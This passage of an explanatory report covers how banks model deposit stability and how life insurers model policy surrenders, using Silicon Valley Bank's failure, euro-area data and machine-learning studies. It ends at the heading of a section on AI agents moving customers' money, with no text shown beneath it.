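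The beta and the decay rate also affect each other. A customer who moves her money to an investment that pays the market rate gains about (1 − β) times that rate. With a beta of 0.12, the gain is 0.9 percentage points when the market rate is 1% and 4 points when it is 4.5%. A low beta makes deposits profitable for the bank, but it also gives customers more to gain by leaving. A bank that estimated the beta and the decay rate while rates were near zero therefore can't assume that both estimates will still hold at 4.5%.

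### What the bank buys with the estimate

If a bank believes that its deposits will stay for years, it can buy long-dated bonds and make long fixed-rate loans, which usually pay more than short ones. The usual check on this is the economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities. When interest rates rise by Δr, EVE changes by roughly

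ΔEVE ≈ −(A × D_A − L × D_L) × Δr

A and L are the values of assets and liabilities, and D_A and D_L are their durations. An asset with a duration of four years loses about 4% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have a duration too, because a bank that can keep paying depositors less than the market rate gains more from doing so as rates rise.

Suppose the invented bank has €100 billion of assets with a duration of four years, €90 billion of deposits and €10 billion of equity. The table shows how a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates changes its economic value of equity (EVE) under three assumptions about depositors.

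| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | €4.0 billion | €3.6 billion | €0.4 billion (4%) |
| 2.5 years | €4.0 billion | €2.25 billion | €1.75 billion (17.5%) |
| 0 (everyone leaves at once) | €4.0 billion | 0 | €4.0 billion (40%) |

If the bank's own rules limit the fall to 10%, the same bonds and depositors put it over the limit when it assumes 2.5 years and within the limit when it assumes four.

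If interest rates rise by four percentage points, the assets lose about €16 billion, more than the bank's equity. The bank is still solvent if depositors stay for four years at the old rate, but not if they all want their money now. A 2024 model of runs by Drechsler and co-authors builds on this, and Ahmed and colleagues describe it in the literature review for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. In the model, the most attentive uninsured depositors withdraw first after rates rise. Their withdrawals make the bank less solvent, so slightly less attentive depositors follow.

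Supervisors limit how long a bank may assume its deposits will stay. In 2016 the Basel Committee set ceilings as part of a standardised method for measuring interest-rate risk. For households' everyday accounts, a bank using the method may count at most 90% as core, with an average maturity of up to five years. For companies' deposits the ceilings are 50% and four years, which limits the average over all such deposits to two years. The European Union's banking regulator caps the average maturity from banks' own models at five years. A bank can stay well below these caps and still overestimate how long its depositors will stay.

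### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology and life-science companies and the venture-capital funds that invest in them. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the US Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, puts the bank's deposits at about $45 billion in 2017, $103.2 billion in 2020 and $191.4 billion in 2021. They passed $200 billion in March 2022. At most $45 billion of that can have been in the bank since 2017, so SVB could not tell from its own records whether most of the money would stay even five years.

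Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per depositor, a small amount for a company that keeps its payroll in the bank. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at similar large banks. More than half of the deposits came from companies backed by venture capital. Many of these companies shared investors, so they would hear the same news and advice.

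Fast growth also hides how quickly customers use up their money. Suppose start-ups spend 40% of their balances each year while new investment adds 60%. Deposits grow by 20% a year and look very stable to anyone who sees only the total. If new investment falls to 10%, deposits shrink by 30% a year, even though every start-up is spending at the same rate as before. Something like this happened in the second half of 2022, when venture-capital investment fell sharply and SVB's clients kept drawing down their accounts. At that stage the clients were facing a common shock, and there was no sign of a run.

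By then SVB had put 55% of its assets into securities, compared with 25% at similar banks. It had classified 78% of these as "held to maturity", which let it record them at cost and ignore changes in their market price. Selling some of them would generally have required it to revalue the whole category. SVB had total assets of about $212 billion, so its held-to-maturity portfolio was about $91 billion. With a weighted average duration of 6.2 years, the portfolio would lose some $5.6 billion in market value for each one-point rise in the relevant interest rates. The bank's equity was $15.5 billion.

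### A limit breach and a longer assumed life

SVB set its own limits on how much EVE could fall. According to a court filing by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and took over the failed bank, a one-percentage-point rise in rates was supposed to reduce EVE by no more than 8%, with an absolute maximum of 10%. For a two-point rise, the limits were 16% and 20%. The Federal Reserve found that SVB had broken its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

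In April 2022, to get back within its interest-rate risk limits, the bank changed its estimate of how long depositors would stay, rather than selling long-dated bonds or buying protection against rising rates. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, reports that the change was based on a consultant's deposit study and in-house analysis, and calls it poorly supported. The bank had little historical data, its deposits were new, its clients were unusual, and rates were rising quickly, which tends to shorten the time deposits stay.

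The Federal Reserve's account does not give the size of the change. In a January 2025 filing, quoted at length in bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the FDIC alleges that the bank raised its "curtailment assumption", described as the overall time that deposits remained with the firm, from 5.5 to 12 years. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it fits the Federal Reserve's description, and bankregblog takes the two to be the same change.

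It is unclear whether the 12 years are an average or a cut-off, a date by which the model treats all remaining deposits as gone. If they are an average, the assumed life more than doubled. If they are a cut-off, and deposits decay at 10% a year, moving it from 5.5 to 12 years would raise the average stay from about 4.2 to 6.8 years. An average of either 12 or 6.8 years would exceed a five-year ceiling like Europe's, but the Federal Reserve lists the lack of regulations on interest-rate risk among the factors that prevented its supervisors from making a thorough assessment.

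As rates kept rising, the bonds' duration lengthened. Customers also moved money from accounts that paid no interest to accounts that did, which shortened the duration of the deposits. SVB soon broke its EVE limits again.

### The liquidity tests

A decay rate is meant to describe years of ordinary behaviour. To prepare for bad months, banks run liquidity stress tests, which compare the cash a bank could raise with the withdrawals it might face over, say, 30 or 90 days. The withdrawal figures are usually assumptions set by hand.

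In November 2021 supervisors told SVB that the main scenario in its liquidity stress test was too mild. The bank had based its deposit assumptions on banks that were not comparable, and it did not sufficiently distinguish between types of customer and account. The scenario also built up gradually instead of starting with an immediate shock. SVB introduced a new test in the summer of 2022 and repeatedly failed it. The shortfall was roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August and $23 billion over 90 days at the end of September.

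The bank slowly began to arrange more borrowing. In October it also changed the test's assumptions about credit lines and payments within the day. These changes lowered the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively, which reduced the shortfall without giving the bank any more cash.

When SVB failed, its stress test still assumed that a large part of the withdrawals would come in days 31 to 90. Supervisors had provisionally concluded that the bank had too little support for this assumption. In the worst case of a sensitivity analysis, moving those withdrawals forward added $27 billion to the outflow in the first 30 days, though the test still spread that outflow over the month.

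### The run of 9 and 10 March

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The inspector general puts withdrawal requests at about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits.

A model with a decay rate of 10% a year expects a bank to lose

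1 − 0.9^(1/252) ≈ 0.04%

of its deposits on each of the 252 trading days in a year. For SVB that would have been about $70 million. The actual requests were some 600 times as large and equal to nearly three years of decay at that rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the decay rate, which nobody estimates in order to forecast a run. But a bank that uses it to choose its bonds is relying on there being no such day before the bonds mature.

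SVB lost more than $40 billion in deposits, about 25% of the total, on 9 March, and management expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. The Californian regulator closed the bank that morning, before it could pay. Accounts of the run often add the two amounts together and say that SVB lost 85% of its deposits in two days, a figure that Ahmed and colleagues repeat. Management's expectation was probably not far off, since the inspector general describes the $100 billion as requests that the bank could not fulfil. Still, anyone who uses SVB to train or test a model has to choose between the 25% that customers withdrew on the bank's last full day and the 85% that they apparently wanted to withdraw over the two days.

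The Federal Reserve compares the run with two failures of 2008. Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days, or roughly $1.2 billion a day each. A committee that had based its worst case on the previous crisis would have underestimated daily withdrawals, in dollars, by a factor of more than 30.

Signature Bank in New York, which also relied mainly on uninsured deposits from businesses, lost about a fifth of its deposits on 10 March, and regulators closed it two days later. The government then guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including uninsured ones. Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023) reports the FDIC's early estimate that the two failures caused $22.5 billion in losses, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. A model trained on depositors' behaviour after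 that weekend would learn partly from the effects of the guarantee, since depositors at other banks had seen the government protect people with large balances.

### Model error and deliberate choice

The Federal Reserve (2023) calls the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in its covering letter, and does not blame machine learning in its findings. But some of what went wrong was ordinary model error.

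The clearest error was in SVB's forecast of net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its assets minus what it pays for its funding. SVB assumed low deposit betas, so its simulations showed this income rising with interest rates, but in late 2022 it fell. Supervisors called the simulations unreliable because they had the direction wrong. Customers moving from accounts that pay no interest to ones that do would produce this kind of error, as in the invented bank above. SVB also had no routine way of noticing the error, because it did no back-testing, which means comparing old forecasts with what happened.

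SVB made the April 2022 change to its deposit estimate after breaking a limit, and the change cured the breach. It also went against the effect that rising rates have on deposits. SVB had commissioned a study, and a bank that is honestly uncertain may revise an estimate in either direction. But the FDIC's filing cites a January 2022 report to the bank's risk committee that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling". If the quotation is representative, the limit determined the estimate, and the bank would not have welcomed a more accurate model. The Federal Reserve is more cautious about the October changes to the liquidity test and says management's intent is unclear.

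The courts have not decided whether the FDIC's allegations against SVB's former executives and directors are true. Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025) reports that a judge allowed the suit to go ahead. Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports that another judge ruled that the court can hold the officers liable for ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than gross negligence.

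The modelling error also influenced management's decisions. Because the income simulations showed a gain from rising rates and a loss from falling ones, management worried about falling rates. In March and July 2022 it removed the hedges that would have protected the bank if rates kept rising. A better estimate of deposit beta would have made those decisions harder to defend.

Machine learning would still have left room for choice, because someone has to pick the training window. At SVB, a window covering 2018 to 2021 would have shown balances that almost only grew. By choosing that window, an analyst who wanted a long deposit life could have got one from a neural network without changing any assumption by hand. A supervisor would have found this harder to spot than an assumption that went from 5.5 to 12.

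### How euro-area banks set their assumptions

SVB was an outlier, so it is a poor guide to how banks in general model deposits. The best evidence comes from *Banking on assumptions* (Coulier, Pancaro and colleagues, 2025), European Central Bank Working Paper 3140, also the source for the assumed maturities in the first section. It uses confidential supervisory data on 67 banks, which make up about 72% of the euro-area banking sector. Each quarter, these banks reported their deposits by maturity band twice, once using contractual maturities and once using the maturities they expected from depositors' behaviour.

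The average of 1.99 years includes the 20% of deposits that the banks treated as having no maturity. If those count as zero, the rest average about 2.5 years, which corresponds to a decay rate of about 33% a year in the simple model above. The banks assigned maturities of more than 15 years to 1.5% of deposits. The standard deviation across banks was 1.33 years, so a five-year ceiling is more than two standard deviations above the average and probably constrains very few banks.

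Coulier and colleagues then regressed the assumed maturity on the make-up of each bank's deposits. They controlled for the bank's other traits, its business model and the quarter, so a change that affected all banks at once could not produce the results. Banks with more household deposits assumed longer maturities, while banks with a higher beta or a history of frequent outflows assumed shorter ones.

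If banks commonly assumed longer deposit maturities to justify holding long-dated assets, as SVB did, those maturities should depend on the assets they held. Coulier and colleagues found no such link, and no sign of "window-dressing" over the whole period. This is reassuring about the typical bank, but a regression on 67 banks could easily miss one or two that did it.

As described in the first section, the weakness was that banks with rate-sensitive deposits did not shorten the maturities they assumed for those deposits when rates rose. According to *The Hidden Maturity of Non-Maturing Deposits* (2026), a summary by the same team, these banks were also no more likely than others to update their models, and the results were similar for the shorter period around SVB's collapse.

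The average assumed maturity could even rise in those months. Suppose a bank has €20 billion of deposits at zero maturity and €80 billion at 2.5 years, for an average of two years. If €7 billion of the zero-maturity deposits leave, the average rises to 2.15 years, though no customer plans to stay longer. The new average may still be right for the customers who remain. It is misleading only if someone reads it as evidence that deposits have become more stable, when the bank has just lost 7% of them.

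The damage was small because most depositors in the euro area reacted slowly. Lecomte (2026) studied bank deposits from 2007 to 2024 and found that banks passed on little of the change in policy rates to instant-access accounts, and less over time. The working paper partly explains this with a model in which customers who cared about interest increasingly moved to higher-yielding savings products, leaving behind those who were less likely to react. Many of the moves in 2022 and 2023 were from instant-access accounts to term deposits. When a customer makes that move within the same bank, the bank pays more interest but keeps the money, so a model can be wrong about the cost of deposits without causing a liquidity crisis.

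### Whether depositors leave faster than they used to

Every deposit model trained on older data is too optimistic if phones and social media have made depositors permanently quicker to leave, but the older data are still useful for most other banks if SVB was simply unusual. Ahmed and colleagues reviewed the research and found no clear answer. They conclude that newer developments had some effect, but that traditional causes, such as a lack of deposit insurance and doubts about a bank's solvency, explain much of what happened in 2023.

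They distinguish the speed of payments from the speed of information. Large American companies could already withdraw money electronically by the late 1970s, so the customers most likely to run had long been able to move it in minutes. By 2023, those customers could also find out faster that others were leaving. SVB's depositors had common backers and coordinated over their phones and on social media.

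Deposits may also be less stable for other reasons. Worldwide, 59% of eligible deposits were uninsured in 2022, about nine percentage points more than in 2015. Money-market funds, which compete with banks for short-term savings, held $6 trillion in the United States in 2023, up from almost nothing in 1980. However, tighter capital rules since the 2008 crisis may have made depositors more confident, though studies disagree on whether regulation makes deposits more stable.

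The evidence on social media is mixed as well. Several studies covered by the review find that it can lower banks' share prices or make a run worse. The Federal Reserve says that social media appears to have fuelled the run on SVB, but the bank's customers also shared investors, who could have phoned them. The SVB case alone is not enough to establish what would have happened without the posts.

Fascione, Scheubel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the App*, looked for such effects in a sample of large European banks. They were interested in extreme outflows, so they used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen point in the distribution of outcomes instead of the average. If the chosen point is the worst 5% of quarters, for example, the method fits a forecast q to the actual flow y by minimising the sum of

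0.05 × (y − q) when y is above q, and 0.95 × (q − y) when y is below q

A flow worse than the forecast, q, is penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is better by the same amount, which pushes q down until only about 5% of quarters are worse. A bank could use this kind of estimate to decide how much cash to hold, since an average doesn't show how bad a bad quarter could be.

Greater use of online banking made extreme outflows slightly larger. Having a mobile app as well did not add to the effect, and neither made deposits more volatile in normal times. Social media mattered only in isolated cases. This is evidence against a general change in depositors' behaviour, at least in Europe. But the sample contains no bank that lost a quarter of its deposits in a day, so it can't rule out a large effect at a bank with a few thousand well-connected corporate customers.

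### Testing a machine-learning deposit model

It is unclear whether a trained model would have forecast the outflows of 2022 and 2023 any better. Published tests of machine-learning deposit models from 2025 and 2026 that cover the whole rise in interest rates, let alone a run, are hard to find. The account-level data needed for such tests are mostly confidential.

The test result depends heavily on how the developer splits the data. The simplest method is to set aside a random fifth of the records, each covering one account in one month, and test the model on those. But the test records then come from the same months as the training records, so the training data already include every market rate in the test. A boosted-tree model could do very well on this test and still forecast the same outflow at 4.5% as at the highest rate in its training data. Training on data up to the end of 2021 and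 testing on the following two years is much harder, because the policy rate in the United States rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022. Even so, this test would cover only one rise in rates, even with data on millions of accounts.

To test a model on runs, the developer would have to set aside whole banks, because depositors at the same bank withdraw together. Few banks have failed, and a failed bank's records stop when the regulator closes it. A developer who trains only on banks that survived gets clean, complete data, but it omits the worst outcomes.

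## Life-insurance surrenders when interest rates or incomes move

Many life-insurance policies are mainly savings contracts. The customer pays premiums for 20 or 30 years, the insurer invests them, mostly in bonds, and the customer then receives a lump sum or a pension. She can usually withdraw her money early, so a life insurer faces much the same problem as a bank that uses deposits to buy long-dated bonds.

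### The surrender option

A surrender option lets a policyholder end a policy early in return for cash, called the surrender value. Policies with this option make up 88% of European life insurers' reserves, the money set aside for policyholders, according to *Life insurance convexity*, an ECB working paper by Grochola, Gründl and Kubitza. For nearly 60% of reserves, the insurer also guarantees the surrender value in advance. European insurers paid out €362 billion on surrendered policies in 2019, or 44% of their life-insurance payouts.

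In Germany the guaranteed amount is roughly the customer's savings so far, minus costs. It stays the same when interest rates rise, although the bonds behind it lose value. Suppose a customer has saved €50,000 and would get €48,750 on surrender, after a 2.5% deduction. If the insurer holds €50,000 of bonds with a duration of eight years, a two-point rise in rates cuts their value to about €42,000. The customer can then exchange a policy backed by about €42,000 of bonds for €48,750 in cash.

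When market rates rise, customers have more reason to surrender their policies because the insurer can't immediately raise the interest it credits to their savings. That interest comes from bonds bought years ago. For example, an insurer might hold ten equal bonds that each pay 2%, with one maturing every year. If market rates jump to 6%, the insurer will have replaced only two of them with 6% bonds after two years, and the portfolio will earn 2.8%. Many policies also guarantee a minimum rate, and customers with a high guarantee have less to gain by leaving.

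### Better returns or a need for cash

Researchers have two competing explanations for why surrenders rise and fall. Under the interest rate hypothesis, customers surrender their policies when they can earn more elsewhere. Under the emergency fund hypothesis, they treat the policy as a reserve and cash it in when they lose a job or can no longer afford the premiums.

*Rising interest rates and liquidity risk in the life insurance sector* (Kubitza, Berdin and Gründl, 2019) cites a German survey in which 35% of respondents named being unable to pay the premiums as a reason to surrender and 31% named more attractive investments. These motives can also work together. A customer who needs cash can borrow instead of surrendering, and borrowing makes more sense if her policy earns much more than the market rate. When market rates rise, a customer with the same need for cash is more likely to surrender.

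*Modelling Dynamic Policyholder Behaviour through Machine Learning Techniques* (Aleandri, 2018) reviews almost a century of studies and concludes that most of the recent ones support the emergency fund hypothesis but not the interest rate hypothesis. The table shows three of the review's American studies and the German results of Grochola and colleagues.

| Market and period | Jobs and incomes | Interest rates |
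|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, whole-life policies, 1955–79 | surrenders rose with unemployment and fell with income | no significant link |
| United States, universal-life policies, 1982–86 | unemployment was the best predictor | weaker than unemployment |
| United States, 1951–98 | strong link with unemployment | strong link |
| Germany, 1996–2019 | not the main question | one point higher, surrenders up 0.25 points |

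The studies conflict partly because they cover different years. Until the late 1970s, American lapse rates were fairly steady and rose mainly in recessions. Then interest rates climbed to record levels, customers surrendered policies to earn more elsewhere, and insurers had to sell bonds when prices were low. An analyst with data up to 1979 could have correctly found that interest rates had hardly mattered, but a forecast based on that finding would have been badly wrong for the next few years.

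In the 2008 crisis, life-insurance lapses in the United States rose in counties that the downturn hit hard. Market interest rates are much the same in every county, so comparing counties mostly removes their effect. The comparison therefore supports the emergency fund hypothesis for that crisis, but it can't show what customers would do if rates rose.

The best evidence for the interest rate hypothesis comes from Grochola and colleagues, who related annual surrender rates at 159 German insurers to the previous year's yield on ten-year government bonds. The state of the economy affects both surrenders and yields, so a simple correlation could mislead. They repeated the analysis using only the movements in German yields that coincided with surprise decisions by the US central bank, which German policyholders are unlikely to have caused. The estimate barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.23 points.

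The effect also depended on the guarantee, as it should if customers compare returns. Among insurers with the most new business, a one-point rise in market rates changed the surrender rate by about

0.82 − 0.26 × guaranteed rate on new policies

percentage points. With a guarantee of 1%, that is 0.56 points. With a guarantee of 3%, it is 0.04, or practically nothing. A company that learned about its customers while it was selling policies with 3% guarantees would have concluded that they ignored interest rates.

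In some crises, interest rates rise while incomes fall. Kubitza and colleagues report that Korean surrender rates on long-term savings policies rose from 1% to 6.3% in 1998, after market rates rose by about four percentage points within a few months. About a third of Korean life insurers left the market. Kubitza and colleagues treat this as a case of rising rates, but Korea was also in a deep recession and unemployment rose sharply, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the increase in surrenders came from higher rates and how much from lost income.

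### Why one crisis is a poor guide to the next

In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs and central banks cut interest rates, but in an inflation shock like that of 2022, central banks raise rates while most people still have work. A model trained on ordinary recessions can wrongly learn that lower interest rates cause more surrenders.

Suppose a one-point rise in market rates truly raises the surrender rate by b = 0.5 points, and a one-point rise in unemployment raises it by c = 0.4 points. The insurer's model includes the market rate but not unemployment. In the training years, unemployment rose by two points for every point that rates fell, so δ, the change in unemployment per point of interest rates, was −2. The model then learns

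b + cδ = 0.5 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.3

The model works well in the training years because low rates went with high surrenders. When rates then rise by three points and unemployment does not change, surrenders should rise by 1.5 points, but the model forecasts a fall of 0.9 points.

Adding unemployment to the inputs solves the problem only if it sometimes moved separately from interest rates.

The type of crisis also affects which customers leave. In a recession, late premiums and a low income are useful warning signs. When interest rates rise, the customers with most to gain from leaving have large savings and low guarantees, and they may never have missed a payment. A retention team that relied on late premiums would call the wrong people. Other inputs, such as the age of the policy, may be useful in both cases. New policies tend to have high surrender rates, perhaps because young customers run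 short of cash more often, or because recent policies carry lower guarantees. A model that relies on policy age might therefore correctly rank customers by their risk of leaving in both crises, but still get the total number of surrenders wrong.

### What the machine-learning studies tested

Three studies that compare machine-learning methods on surrenders or lapses used very different data.

| Study | Data and period | Training and testing | Main result |
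|---|---|---|---|
| Loisel and colleagues | 629,331 policies sold in Taiwan from 1998 to 2013 | ten random parts; train on one, test on the other nine | XGBoost 78.9% correct, logistic regression 76.6% |
| Aleandri | 11,770 yearly records from a large Italian insurer, 2005–15 | training sample with half lapses; all other records for testing | AUC 0.72 for averaged trees, about 0.65 for logistic regression |
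| Kiermayer | four simulated portfolios of endowment policies | predictions checked against known true probabilities | XGBoost consistently best |

Loisel and colleagues had plenty of data, including from the years of the global financial crisis, but they split the policies at random. They therefore tested the model only on other customers from the same period as the training data, the problem described earlier for deposit models. The model also predicted only whether a policy had lapsed at any time before September 2013, and its inputs did not include interest rates or unemployment, so it can't forecast how many customers will leave in a given year, whatever the economy does.

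About 39% of the policies lapsed, so a model could reach about 61% accuracy by predicting that none would lapse. The inputs also included the date of sale. A policy sold in 1998 had 15 years in which to lapse and one sold in July 2013 had about a month, so part of the reported accuracy may just reflect how long each policy had existed.

The version of XGBoost that Loisel and colleagues trained to maximise retention gains was right only 76.7% of the time, about as often as logistic regression. It still produced the largest estimated gain, mainly because only 18,204 of its offers went to customers who would have stayed anyway, compared with 38,450 for the ordinary version. These estimates depend on assumptions, including that a fifth of would-be leavers accept the offer. Fewer might accept in a cash emergency, and the insurer would find out only after making the offers.

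Aleandri's data covered the financial crisis and the Italian debt crisis of 2011–12. The model's only market input was the gap between a government bond rate and the rate credited to the policy. Aleandri left out unemployment and national income, arguing that they change smoothly and that the period was short. This choice is reasonable for one company's records, but it left the model with only indirect signs of financial distress, such as the size of the premium, which was the most important predictor.

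The test records again came from the same years as the training records. Because each policy has a record for every year it stays in force, the same customer could also appear in both sets. This overlap makes the test easier, but a single decision tree still had an AUC of only about 0.54. Averaging 40 trees trained on random resamples of the data raised the AUC to 0.72, compared with about 0.85 on the training records.

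Aleandri balanced the training sample so that half of its records were lapses, compared with about 10% of the original data. Analysts often do this to help a model recognise a rare event, but Kiermayer shows that it biases the predicted probabilities. By the base-rate formula given earlier, a raw prediction of 50% from such a sample corresponds to a true probability of about 10%. In one of Aleandri's profit simulations, a customer leaves in the first year in which her predicted probability exceeds 50%, and the average profit on an example policy falls from about 3,500 to about 2,000. Unless Aleandri rescaled the predictions first, simulated customers leave when their real chance of leaving is only a little above 10%, and the simulation overstates the loss.

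Kiermayer could measure this bias because the true probabilities are known in simulated data. But the simulated customers follow surrender patterns taken from earlier research, which limits what the study can show about a crisis. Kiermayer also recommends checking the average surrender rate for each calendar year, because a single score for all years can hide a change in behaviour.

None of the three studies trained a model on calm years and then tested it on a later real crisis. Milhaud's logit model of Spanish policies, described in the section on simultaneous departures, was tested on later years and predicted them badly. Neither that result, which comes from one model at one company, nor the good results in Taiwan and Italy show how well boosted trees would have done on such a test.

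### Italy and France after 2022

Euro-area interest rates rose steeply from 2022. Grochola and colleagues cite a report by the rating agency Fitch that life insurers faced large increases in surrender payouts, which Fitch described as "a significant change in customer behavior".

The best-known insurer to fail was Eurovita, an Italian life insurer. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and made high surrenders more likely, and it was short of capital. In early 2023 the regulator put the company under special administration and suspended surrenders. Customers had to wait to cash in their policies until the autumn, when a new company backed by five large insurers took the policies over.

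Doubt about the company itself gave Eurovita's customers a reason to leave that neither of the usual explanations covers. Kubitza and colleagues give earlier examples. Surrenders at the German insurer Mannheimer Leben rose to 15% a year after large investment losses in 2003–04. Customers of the Belgian insurer Ethias withdrew €110 million in three days in 2008, after capital losses and a downgrade. Such cases usually involve one insurer, whereas a rise in interest rates affects all insurers. At Eurovita, the rise in rates helped to cause the doubts, so a model that treated the two as independent risks would have underestimated how likely they were to occur together.

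The suspension also distorted Eurovita's data, because customers who wanted to leave in spring 2023 were recorded as having stayed. Redemption limits distort fund data in the same way.

Under France's Sapin 2 law, regulators can limit surrender payments for up to three months, but they did not need to do so when interest rates rose. French savers withdrew more from traditional life-insurance funds than they paid in, but insurers used reserves of undistributed profits to raise credited rates faster than their bond income alone would have allowed. Savers also get better tax treatment once they have held a policy for eight years. A model trained on Italian surrenders that lacked inputs for these reserves and the tax rule would probably overestimate French surrenders, even with the right market rate.

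### A sharp rise and a slow rise in simulations

Researchers can also simulate a crisis that the records don't contain. Two teams with two members in common, Kubitza and colleagues and Grochola and colleagues, each modelled a typical German life insurer as it stood at the end of 2015. Kubitza's team simulated a sharp rise in interest rates, with a slow rise for comparison, and Grochola's team simulated a slow rise.

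| | Kubitza and colleagues, sharp rise | Kubitza and colleagues, slow rise | Grochola and colleagues, slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | up 4.5 points in two years, then stable | up about 0.3 points a year for ten years | up about 0.25 points a year for ten years |
| Surrender rate at the start | 2.86% a year | 2.86% a year | about 3.3% a year |
| Surrender rate later | over 20% a year | about 13% a year on average in years 6–10 | nearly 12% in year 10 |
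| Assets sold | 12% of initial assets over ten years | 3% of initial assets over ten years | nearly 3% of assets in year 10 alone |

(The 13% is worked out from the study's figure of 51% of policyholders surrendering over five years.)

The surrender rates in the two slow scenarios are close, so most of the difference between "over 20%" and "nearly 12%" comes from the size and speed of the rise. In a sharp rise, market rates move far above credited rates before the insurer has replaced many of its bonds. In the slow rise, the insurer's investment return falls for years because the new bonds it buys still pay less than the old ones that mature. Market rates therefore move above credited rates gradually, and the insurer has a positive cash flow for about seven years before it has to sell anything.

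The sales figures are harder to compare because Grochola and colleagues report yearly sales and include bonds the insurer sells to keep its mix of assets constant, as well as those it sells to raise cash. They attribute nearly two percentage points of the sales in the tenth year to customers' response to interest rates, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 2% of investments. Sales also depend heavily on the length of the insurer's bonds. The insurer sells 0.4% of its assets in an average year when the bonds' average duration is 7.4 years, and 2.1% when it is 11.2 years, because longer bonds keep credited rates low for longer.

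How strongly simulated customers respond to interest rates is partly an assumption. In the Frankfurt model, V is the value of keeping a policy, per euro of surrender value:

V = (1 / 0.975) × [(1 + credited rate) / (1 + market rate)]^(years left)

surrender rate = 1 − Φ(0.113 + 1.241 ln V + 0.548 ln(2 + age of policy))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The table applies these formulas to a 30-year policy with a credited rate of 3.3%.

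| Market rate | V, new policy | Surrender rate, new policy | Surrender rate, ten-year-old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22% | 1.89 | 10% | 2% |
| 3.30% | 1.03 | 30% | 7% |
| 5.72% | 0.51 | 63% | 18% |

The 10% is in line with observed surrender rates on new policies. Kubitza and colleagues chose the 30% themselves, as a plausible rate when the market pays as much as the policy. The 63% follows from the shape of the curve. The result of more than 20% a year therefore depends on a number that nobody had observed in Germany. They note that the national surrender rate there had not exceeded 4.12% in any year since 1974.

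Grochola and colleagues instead matched their curve to the surrender rates that German insurers reported around the start of the simulation. But their result also far exceeds the historical pattern. Historically, the surrender rate rose by an average of 0.25 percentage points for each point that interest rates rose. Interest rates rise by 2.5 points over the simulation's ten years, which at that rate would raise surrenders from 3.3% to about 3.9%. The simulated increase is roughly 14 times as large. Grochola and colleagues explain that the simulation starts from very low interest rates and guarantees, which make customers more sensitive to rate changes. Their historical data do show a stronger response when rates are low, which supports a larger increase than the average implies, but hardly one 14 times as large.

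Both models also assume that customers expect today's credited rate to last for the rest of the policy. Customers who realised that the insurer would eventually raise it would have less reason to leave. On the other hand, customers in these models don't react to one another, so the simulations leave out the contagion described in the section on simultaneous departures.

Fire sales do not ruin the insurer in either simulation. In the sharp rise, losses from selling assets in a hurry stay below 2% of the insurer's equity because the sales are spread over ten years. Paying surrender values that exceed what the policies are now worth does more damage. It can reduce the insurer's capital ratio by up to 30% when the insurer values everything at market prices.

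### The 40% mass-lapse shock

The European Union's solvency rules for insurers, Solvency II, require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For lapse risk, an insurer using the standard formula calculates its loss in three scenarios: lapse rates rise permanently by half, lapse rates fall permanently by half, or 40% of policies end at once (70% for certain group pension policies). The last scenario is known as the mass-lapse shock. The insurer must hold capital against the largest of the three losses.

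Kubitza and colleagues trace the 40% to a 2009 paper by the committee of European insurance supervisors that preceded EIOPA, and say that the figure is meant to represent an extreme situation similar to a bank run. It is not an estimate from surrender records. They used it as a reference point when they chose a milder 30% for their own simulation, so the simulation is not independent evidence that the regulators' figure is about right.

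The shock applies only to policies on which the insurer would lose money if the customer left, so the cost of the same 40% shock can change greatly with interest rates. Suppose each of the invented insurer's 100,000 policies has a surrender value of €48,750. When market rates are low, keeping the promises on a policy might cost the insurer €60,000 in today's money. The insurer gains €11,250 if the customer leaves, so the policy is exempt from the shock. After a steep rise in rates, the same promises might cost only €40,000. The insurer then loses €8,750 on each surrender, and the shock costs 40,000 × €8,750 = €350 million.

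However, the insurer would need €1.95 billion in cash to pay 40,000 customers. The capital rule covers the loss but doesn't ensure that the insurer can raise the cash in time.

Observed surrender rates are far below 40%. Grochola and colleagues put 12% a year at the 97th percentile of German insurers' rates between 1996 and 2019, and cite research that puts a German mass cancellation at 20–25%. But these figures can't show that 40% is excessive, because even 50 years of records would have only a 22% chance of containing a one-in-200-year event if years were independent. The real chance is probably lower still, because interest rates fell for most of the period, which makes the years dependent on each other.

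Solvency II also requires insurers to base their assumptions about customers on past behaviour. They must consider how much customers stood to gain from leaving, economic conditions at the time, and how earlier projections compared with what happened. This would reveal that a model was built only on data from periods of falling rates, but it wouldn't provide data from periods of rising rates. Insurers can use data from abroad, such as Korea in 1998 or America around 1980, but differences in guarantees, taxes and products make the figures hard to apply elsewhere. Aleandri says that the Italian results apply to one portfolio and could be completely different for another, and advises against looking for a single, stable set of causes.

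## When AI agents move customers' money

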